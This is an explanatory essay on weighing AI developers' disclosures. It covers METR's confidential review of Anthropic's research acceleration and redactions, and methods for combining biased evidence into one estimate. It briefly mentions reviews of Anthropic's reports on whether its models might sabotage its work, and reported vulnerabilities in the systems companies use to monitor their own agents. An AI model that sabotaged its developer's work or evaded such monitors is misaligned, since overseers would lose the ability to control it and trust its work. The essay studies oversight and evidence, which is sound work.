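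Readers of AI announcements rarely get that kind of feedback. They may never learn the missing score, and by the time an outsider measures it, the company has often released another model. So the experiment gives some reason to think that readers are also too trusting when developers omit results. But readers who respond by assuming the worst could easily be too suspicious, because the silent player in the experiment had something to withhold, whereas an AI company may have nothing.

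### Statements that are costly to fake

A company's disclosure deserves more weight when a false statement would cost the company money. In Grossman's example, a diamond seller can guarantee in writing that the buyer may return the stone if an objective party finds it weighs less than promised. When quality is too hard to verify, a seller can guarantee something related that is easy to observe, such as that a car will not break down. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for certain errors. This promise would be expensive for a company that expects frequent errors, so it is better evidence of reliability than praise in a launch post.

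Securities filings, the documents companies submit to regulators when they sell shares or report to investors, are risky to falsify for a different reason. In the United States, a company that makes a false statement about something important to investors risks lawsuits and penalties. Suppose a company would make a certain claim 90% of the time if it were true. If it were false, the company would make it 30% of the time in a blog post but only 3% of the time in a filing. A reader who starts at even odds should be 75% confident after reading the blog post and about 97% confident after the filing. These rates are also invented, but they show how much a penalty for lying can add to a claim's credibility.

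A true figure in a filing can still mislead. A company might report that its AI agent resolves 80% of customer requests without human help. Out of 1,000 requests, 750 might be password resets, all of which the agent resolves, and 250 might be harder problems, of which it resolves 50. The 80% would be correct, but the agent would resolve only 20% of the harder problems. The definition of "resolves" could be just as misleading if, for example, it includes customers who gave up. US law forbids some misleading half-truths as well as outright lies, but a company can define its terms in a footnote and still leave most readers with the wrong impression.

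The choice of figures can mislead too. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts, all of them true, and the buyer's best response is to assume that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers can apply the same rule to a filing or a launch post. If a company lists ten comparable benchmarks, and the least impressive result is a tie with a competitor, readers should not expect the model to win on the ones it left out. The rule is too harsh if the company never ran the other tests.

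Securities laws also differ from ordinary laws against fraud in that they require sellers to disclose particular facts, rather than just forbidding lies. Grossman calls them the best examples of such laws. If a company must report a certain kind of bad news and would face heavy penalties for hiding it, its silence is mildly reassuring. But these duties cover matters that affect investors, and a model's score on a virology test may not be one of them.

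A statement can also be credible because it goes against the speaker's interests. OpenAI's modest estimate of how many research tasks its agents complete looks like an example, although the company's incentives on automated research are mixed. Warnings in filings, such as "Our models may behave in unexpected ways," are harder to judge because companies include them partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. A general warning that every company would print is hardly evidence, but disclosure of a specific loss or a named failure is much better evidence.

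### Silence after criticism

When an outsider publishes bad news about a model, the developer's reasons for staying silent change. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who withhold moderately bad news until investors independently learn of something that sounds worse. The managers then disclose their own news to show that things are not as bad as feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model gives dangerous advice in 40% of conversations, a developer that has measured 10% has a good reason to publish its own figure. A developer that still publishes nothing may have no reassuring figure, or may never have measured the rate.

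The largest count of company responses to criticism covers mitigations rather than competing measurements. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

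That count is good evidence that outsiders can seldom see a company act on a finding, but it shows little about whether the findings were right. A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that ignored a correct warning, published a detailed rebuttal, or fixed the problem without crediting anyone would therefore be among the 154. The 25 documented responses don't prove that those findings were right either, since a company may find it easier to add a safeguard than to argue.

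A company's silence would be only weak evidence that a finding is wrong, even on an assumption that favours the companies. Suppose that 143 of the 179 findings, or 80%, were right, and that companies responded only to findings that were right. All 25 responses then belong to the 143, which leaves 118 correct findings among the 154 without a response. The chance that a finding is right falls from 80% to 77% when the company does not respond. The evaluator's methods are a far better guide to whether the finding was right. The possibility of quiet fixes matters more for claims about the current product. The model may no longer do what the evaluator found, and only a new test can show whether it does.

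Governments did not do much with the findings either. The Belfer Center paper documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, inspired by the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. If companies had to answer every serious finding with a fix or with evidence against it, a missing answer would be much more informative than it is now.

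## Confidential disclosures and the evaluators who see them

A company may show a few outsiders, in confidence, results it does not publish. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data, including scores of models it had not released. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have METR's informed judgement about Anthropic's internal frontier but few ways to check it.

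Only a developer's own records show how good its unreleased models are, how much compute each model took and how quickly the company's training methods became more efficient. Outsiders can only estimate these things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

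A developer also knows how its own staff use AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company rates its AI research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI does everything alone). By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders could not have collected these figures and can't tell whether the ratings are right, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI's work.

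### Who may read what

Most confidential evidence reaches outsiders because a company chooses to share it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again read the unredacted text, and it discussed what the public version left out. Such reviews are useful even when the evaluator can't reveal the missing passages, because readers learn whether an informed outsider thinks the omissions matter.

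Governments have also begun to require disclosures. A guide for company staff, listed among METR's *Notes*, covers California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

| Channel | Who reads the confidential material | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Evaluators the company invites | In use, on terms that vary by project |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | In use; under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
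| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. The office can read much more than the public, which gets at most a summary. But a company may never have to report a model it only uses internally, because the duty applies when a model is put on the market.

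California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can't get these summaries through a records request. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art, so even a leading model can fall outside the definition. New York's legislators have amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, including the requirement to send summaries.

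A summary written by the company is also a weak substitute for its data. METR found the miscounted answer in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report only because it had more than the public summary, so an official who receives only a summary could not have found it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages deliberate lies, but an honest error or a generous interpretation is much harder to catch.

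### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. As usual, METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

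Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see:

- benchmark scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and the agents' spending on them
- past data on training compute, efficiency and the strength of models at each stage of training
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which progress
- lines of code, staff surveys and the company's own analyses of open questions
- documents on research that AI had contributed autonomously
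- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR met often with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback, so METR depended on Anthropic for part of the analysis as well as for the data.

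*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tasks, but at Anthropic it relied on scores the company had measured, so any error in those scores would carry over into METR's conclusions.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the team's judgement after seeing everything, including what readers can't see, rather than a statistical interval.

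### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before.

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

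Besides accounting for the extra 0.2, those models can help show whether progress has sped up lastingly or made a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that with released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Suppose a company's score has been rising by one point a month, and six months after a suspected change its newest model is 12 points higher instead of six. Either the rate has doubled or one model brought a one-off gain of six points. After a year, the total gain would be 24 points if the rate had doubled and 18 if there had been a single jump. Testing a model already in use inside the company can show which happened, months before the public sees that model. According to Brinsa, METR's newer data made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

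Dates need as much care as scores. METR knew the day each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. Dating released models by their public launch but unreleased ones by their first internal use would place the newest models too early on the chart, and progress would seem to speed up even if it hadn't. Using the internal date for every model avoids this.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can also move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

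The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first possibility would cast doubt on the 1.9 estimate, because the calculation divides by the earlier rate. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 25% higher than measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

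Errors could go the other way too. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model changes in practice. But the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so "twice as fast" is a claim about one company's progress on one type of task.

### Twelve times faster at one's own work

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. The average speedup reported in October was about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

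METR treated these votes as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, as METR (2026) noted when it criticised the staff survey in the February risk report. Someone who works with AI all day has to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, and may never have done it that way.

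Even an accurate answer would measure something else. A researcher may prepare an experiment twelve times faster and then wait just as long for the training run. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up by a factor k, and the other half on things it doesn't speed up. The whole process then becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

times faster. With k = 6 the result is 1.71, and with k = 12 it is 1.85. Doubling the reported gain therefore adds only about 8% to the company's speed, and no value of k could bring it above 2. The half is invented, and the limit would be higher if AI also saved training time, for instance by finding more efficient methods. But the example shows how an honest twelvefold answer and a doubling of the company's pace could both be right.

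The extra work may also be less valuable than the work people did before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Presumably they had skipped the less promising experiments, so the number of discoveries grows more slowly than the number of experiments.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring was a more plausible cause, and one researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. METR tentatively thinks that non-AI causes played a large role in late 2025 but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and without AI the company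 would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is an informed guess, since Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

METR was told that most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, rather than from AI doing research on its own, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detail.

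### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic had already answered this publicly in its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering February to July. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

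METR had also read the private version, which was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From data in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

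KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public statement was not false, since the central estimate was below two, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. If the estimate was, say, 1.97, with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely too high would lower that chance, but probably not enough to justify leaving it out.

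The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. She said it looked to her, from the assessment and Anthropic's policy, as if the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

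None of this shows that Anthropic generally hides bad news. In the same report, it disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its safeguard classifiers for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the amount of alarming new information moderately encouraging, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst. The wording on acceleration is a good reason not to take that for granted.

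The review also came late, almost four months after 15 July, and Models 3 and 4 had finished training in the meantime. At twice the earlier rate, four months yield roughly as much progress as eight used to. An evaluator can be entirely right about the models in a risk report and still tell readers little about the ones the company is using when the review comes out.

### Redactions and the reasons for them

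Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

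Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had explained why such limits matter. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to rely on their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She adds that companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is socially and legally difficult in private. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than company employees do, could join the discussion. Readers could also tell competent evaluators from lenient ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

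Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR says the Anthropic assessment falls short of this standard, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

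Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access to companies produces useful results. METR's assessment shows why the distinction between access and evidence matters. Readers can learn from a list of data sources what METR had the chance to discover, but not what the data showed or how well METR interpreted them. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so another competent team might have read the same files differently.

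Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details of exactly what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

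His argument is strongest for technical details, such as a training method that competitors haven't discovered. Cotra's is strongest for evidence about risks and safeguards, where she wants others to copy what a company discloses. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on whether a company can disclose how fast it is improving without revealing how. Sometimes it can, for example by publishing how much its training efficiency improved each quarter without naming any techniques. A competitor might still infer from that number that a certain line of research is worth pursuing, but it would learn much less than from a description of the method.

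Outsiders also can't easily tell which of McCandlish's two reasons explains a redaction, because a company protecting its profits and a company trying to avoid a race would both remove the details of a valuable method. The commercial reason also applies to facts that would help no competitor but might embarrass the company, and readers can't see whether Anthropic removed any. METR's description of the redactions offers some protection, because METR can use it to flag a finding that depends on hidden evidence.

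Time should weaken McCandlish's objection. A description of what accelerated research in October 2026 would be a poor roadmap by late 2027 if progress continues at anything like its present pace. The open letter on embedded evaluators allows only temporary redactions, and most of McCandlish's argument is compatible with a fixed date for releasing the missing evidence. A fixed date would also give METR a reason to be careful now, because other researchers could later check its reading of that evidence. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the same evidence independently. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

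### What to believe when only the conclusion is public

METR's work contains several conclusions, and readers have to take more on trust for some than for others.

| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The interval, the alternative analyses and the lower figure with other developers' models | Anthropic's scores, which METR did not measure itself |
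| Faster growth in compute was not the cause | METR's stated confidence | Anthropic's compute records and METR's reading of them |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Accounts of interviews and polls | METR's judgement about competing causes |
| No bottleneck is likely to stop progress within 12 months | METR's admission that its view changed several times | Almost all of the analysis, which Anthropic redacted |

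The stated access is most useful for judging how much METR could have missed. METR saw data on compute, staffing and unreleased models, which are the obvious places to look for other explanations. It could not have noticed a problem in material Anthropic withheld, and it might have missed one that would appear only when somebody used the models. METR's review is therefore better evidence of what the company's records show than of what the new models can do in practice.

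METR's record gives good reason to believe that it would publish an unwelcome finding. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and METR's *Updates* lists reports of new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need the companies' money. But it needs their permission to do further evaluations, and security concerns may make them hesitate to give it. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

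This record is stronger evidence of METR's independence than of its accuracy. Readers would need to compare many of its confidential judgements with evidence that came out later to know how accurate they are, and few such comparisons are possible yet.

METR's change of mind is mildly reassuring. Before the assessment, its team did not expect a substantial acceleration, because AI progress tends to bring diminishing returns and to depend on growing compute. People are more likely to find what they expect, and METR found the opposite, so the confidential evidence must have been fairly persuasive, at least to METR.

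Anthropic's interests are less clear. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Its chief executive had also called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. But a high figure also raises awkward questions about the company's own safety threshold. McCandlish's statement that many of METR's conclusions match his own adds little support, since he had access to the same data and works for the company that supplied it.

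The published figures do not confirm one another. The 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's system card and METR's 1.9 come from the same index and many of the same models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, which restates the same result. The estimate with other developers' models uses some new data and is lower, at 1.4.

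A reader who sees only the public version can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models improved faster on checkable tasks in the year to October 2026 than they had before. A reasonable central estimate is that they improved about twice as fast, with a range at least as wide as METR's 1.3 to 3, because readers know less than METR does. Readers should be much less confident in the 80% figure. The finding about bottlenecks should hardly change anyone's mind, since METR itself is unsure of it and the analysis isn't public.

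When Anthropic releases these models or their successors, Epoch AI and others can partly check METR's measurement by scoring them without the company's help. If the released models fall back to the trend from before October 2025, either the acceleration was temporary or the internal scores were misleading. Scores well above that trend would support METR's measurement, but would not show how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

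## Combining unequal sources into one estimate

Academic studies, outside tests and developers' own figures often give different answers to the same question. A simple average would treat them as equally good, and earlier sections have given many reasons to think they aren't. Examiners and medical researchers have worked on similar problems for decades, and their methods apply fairly well to AI. The first step is to express the results in the same units.

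### One scale for many tests

A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. The capabilities index deals with this through an item response model, a tool from educational testing. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Scores rise almost in a straight line near that point and level off towards 0% and 100%. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o.

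Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so the researchers collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the values that best reproduced them. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the method can compare two models with no test in common as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The data cannot determine the index's zero point, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. They cannot determine the size of a unit either. The researchers had to choose both, so only differences on the index are meaningful.

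To place a new score s on the scale, one turns the formula around:

C_m = D_b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b.

This works badly for scores near 0% or 100%, so they deserve little weight. On the invented benchmark, an improvement from 50% to 52% raises the estimated capability by 0.03, while one from 97% to 99% raises it by 0.37. The second increase equals about eight months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, but a few mistakes in the answer key could produce it.

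The researchers also fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The line accounts for 85% of the variation, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units of capability. Readers can use it to compare a time horizon with a benchmark score, though it is based on models released up to 2025. Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to forecasts that use ECI scores to continue it.

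### What one number hides

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. The researchers acknowledge that this is false, and chose the simplest formula to find out whether it would still be useful. It mostly is, accounting for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The exceptions include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software problems, and several Claude models that did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. A buyer who wants a model to read scanned forms should therefore look for results on images instead of relying on the index.

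The score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice without adding new information. The paper's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it leaves out speed and price.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found no acceleration in the fourth, which was based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived, so a change could easily have gone undetected. But the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models against automatic checks, so a rise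 in the ECI is weaker evidence of progress in other areas.

Some results don't fit on this scale, such as the number of patients in a trial who identify their illness. A reader can combine those in another unit, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses. The next step works on any scale where it is reasonable to treat errors as adding to or subtracting from the true value.

### Shifting and widening

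Results in the same units can still be wrong in different directions. Medical researchers have often dealt with weak studies by excluding them or giving them less weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. Lower weights reduce a biased study's influence but don't correct its bias. If every academic study gives an estimate that is too low, halving their weight still leaves the average too low.

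Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, proposed correcting each study first. Their example was an injection, called anti-D, that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies dangerous to later babies. Britain's advisory body on treatments had found 11 relevant studies and based its conclusions mainly on the two most relevant. Turner and colleagues wanted to use more of the evidence, and kept eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Their procedure has four steps:

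1. Define the question precisely.
2. For each study, write a short plan of an ideal version, with the same aim but no mistakes.
3. Compare the real study with its ideal version to find internal biases.
4. Compare the ideal version with the question to find external biases.

AI tests have both internal and external biases. An internal bias makes the score wrong even for the model tested, as when the test software cuts off the model's answers. A sound test of a two-year-old model has an external bias if it is used to estimate what the best released models can do, because the score is right for the old model but too low for the newer ones.

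Four assessors then judged the size of each bias. They did not have to name an exact figure. Each marked a range that they thought twice as likely to contain the true bias as not, and the researchers took the middle of the range as the expected bias and half its width as the standard error. Bias adjustment uses both numbers. The expected bias shifts the result, and the standard error widens its uncertainty, so that each study has

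weight = 1 / (sampling variance + bias variance).

The estimate is the weighted average of the shifted results, and its standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed weights.

In the anti-D studies, the injection's estimated effect became slightly larger (the odds ratio moved from 0.28 to 0.25) and the variance of the estimate almost tripled, but the evidence for the injection remained strong. The largest study lost the most influence, because its large sample had made its result look very precise without reducing its bias. Similarly, when a developer runs its model on thousands of questions, the sampling error almost disappears, but the error from choosing a flattering test does not shrink.

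### An invented example

Suppose three sources report how well the best released AI models do some kind of office work, and someone has converted their results to a scale like the ECI. An academic study gives 142, a developer 158 and a nonprofit 153. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The academic study used an older model with poor settings, so its result needs a shift of +10, close to the typical gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured. The developer probably chose tests that suit its model, so its result needs a shift of −2. The nonprofit had little time for elicitation, so its result needs a shift of +1. The "bias error" in the table is the standard error of each shift. The academic study's bias error of 4 means its true shift is about twice as likely to lie between 6 and 14 as outside that range.

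| Source | Result | Standard error | Shift | Bias error | Adjusted result | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic study | 142 | 1 | +10 | 4 | 152 | 44% | 21% |
| Developer | 158 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 156 | 44% | 35% |
| Nonprofit | 153 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 154 | 11% | 44% |

Plain weighting uses only the sampling errors. The weights are 1, 1 and 0.25, and the estimate is

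(142 + 158 + 0.25 × 153) / 2.25 = 150.3,

with a standard error of 0.7. That precision is absurd. The academic and developer results are 16 points apart, which is more than eleven times the standard error of their difference, so something other than chance must separate them.

With bias adjustment, the variances are 1 + 16 = 17 for the academic study, 1 + 9 = 10 for the developer and 4 + 4 = 8 for the nonprofit. The estimate is

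(152/17 + 156/10 + 154/8) / (1/17 + 1/10 + 1/8) = 154.3,

with a standard error of 1.9. Under a normal curve, the chance that the true value exceeds 157 rises from almost nothing to about 7%. Someone who has to prepare for a capability that appears at 157 would want to know that.

Shifting the results but keeping the original weights would give 154.0 with a standard error of 0.7, so the shifts account for nearly all of the movement in the estimate. But the chance of exceeding 157 would then be only a few in a million. Almost all of the 7% chance comes from the widening, which accounts for uncertainty in the shifts.

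A more common response to conflicting studies is a random-effects model, which uses the results to estimate how much the studies differ beyond chance. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* explains that researchers use such models routinely, but that systematic bias is harder to handle. A standard random-effects calculation on the three unadjusted results gives 151.0 with a standard error of 5.7. The standard error reflects the disagreement between the studies, but the calculation treats the academic study as equally likely to be too high or too low. Analysts who know that the study used an old model can improve the estimate by adjusting for the bias this probably caused.

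### When the biases are shared or the shifts are wrong

The calculation assumes that the three bias errors are independent, but they may not be. For example, all three sources might use tasks with checkable answers, or the nonprofit might have followed the developer's setup guide. The table shows how much this and other mistakes would matter. The first two changes keep the original weights.

| Change to the example | Estimate | Standard error | Chance of exceeding 157 |
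|---|---|---|---|
| None | 154.3 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the bias errors | 154.3 | 2.5 | 14% |
| An extra error common to all three, with standard error 3 | 154.3 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Academic shift of +3.5 instead of +10 | 152.9 | 1.9 | 2% |
| No shift for the developer | 155.0 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Shift of −5 for the developer | 153.2 | 1.9 | 2% |
| All three shifts two points higher | 156.3 | 1.9 | 35% |

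Shared errors don't change the estimate, but they make it less certain. Adding sources hardly helps, for the same reason that five reports based on one test count as little more than one. If every source shares an additional error of 3 points, the standard error of the average can't fall below 3, even with a hundred sources. Turner and colleagues expected individual biases to run in the same direction across trials, but they ignored this in their calculation and warned that the true uncertainty was therefore larger than they reported.

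A mistake in a single shift has a limited effect on the estimate. Changing the academic shift by 6.5 points moves the estimate by only 1.3, because the study now has a fifth of the weight. With the plain weights, the estimate would have moved by 2.9. The chance of exceeding 157 is much less stable than the estimate, ranging from 2% to 35% in the table. A reader should report it as "somewhere between a few percent and a third" unless the shifts are based on more than guesses.

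People who choose the shifts can also cheat, perhaps without noticing. In the example, the raw results spanned 16 points, but the adjusted ones lie within four points of one another. Close agreement after adjustment could mean that the assessors understood the biases, or that they looked at the results and picked shifts that would reconcile them. Turner and colleagues wanted assessors to judge biases without knowing the results wherever possible, though experts in a field have often read the papers already. For AI evidence, an easy precaution would be to write down the shifts before converting the results to a common scale.

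Measurements of bias are a better basis for adjusting estimates than opinions. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* describes a later version of the medical method, which combines data on past biases with a detailed assessment of each trial. AI researchers have a few such measurements, including the audit of academic studies and Epoch AI's reruns of developers' GPQA Diamond scores. They have hardly any data on how far confidential evidence differs from published evidence, so for now they have to use judgement to adjust for that difference.

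### Weighting experts by their record

When several experts judge a shift, their answers need to be combined. Turner and colleagues used the median of their four assessors' answers. They considered giving more weight to assessors who knew more about a particular area, but expected such weights to be hard to choose. The choice hardly mattered in their case, since each assessor's opinions alone gave an odds ratio between 0.25 and 0.31.

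The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to choose the weights by testing the experts. Each expert answers a set of questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of falling below it and 5% above. The weight is then

calibration × information,

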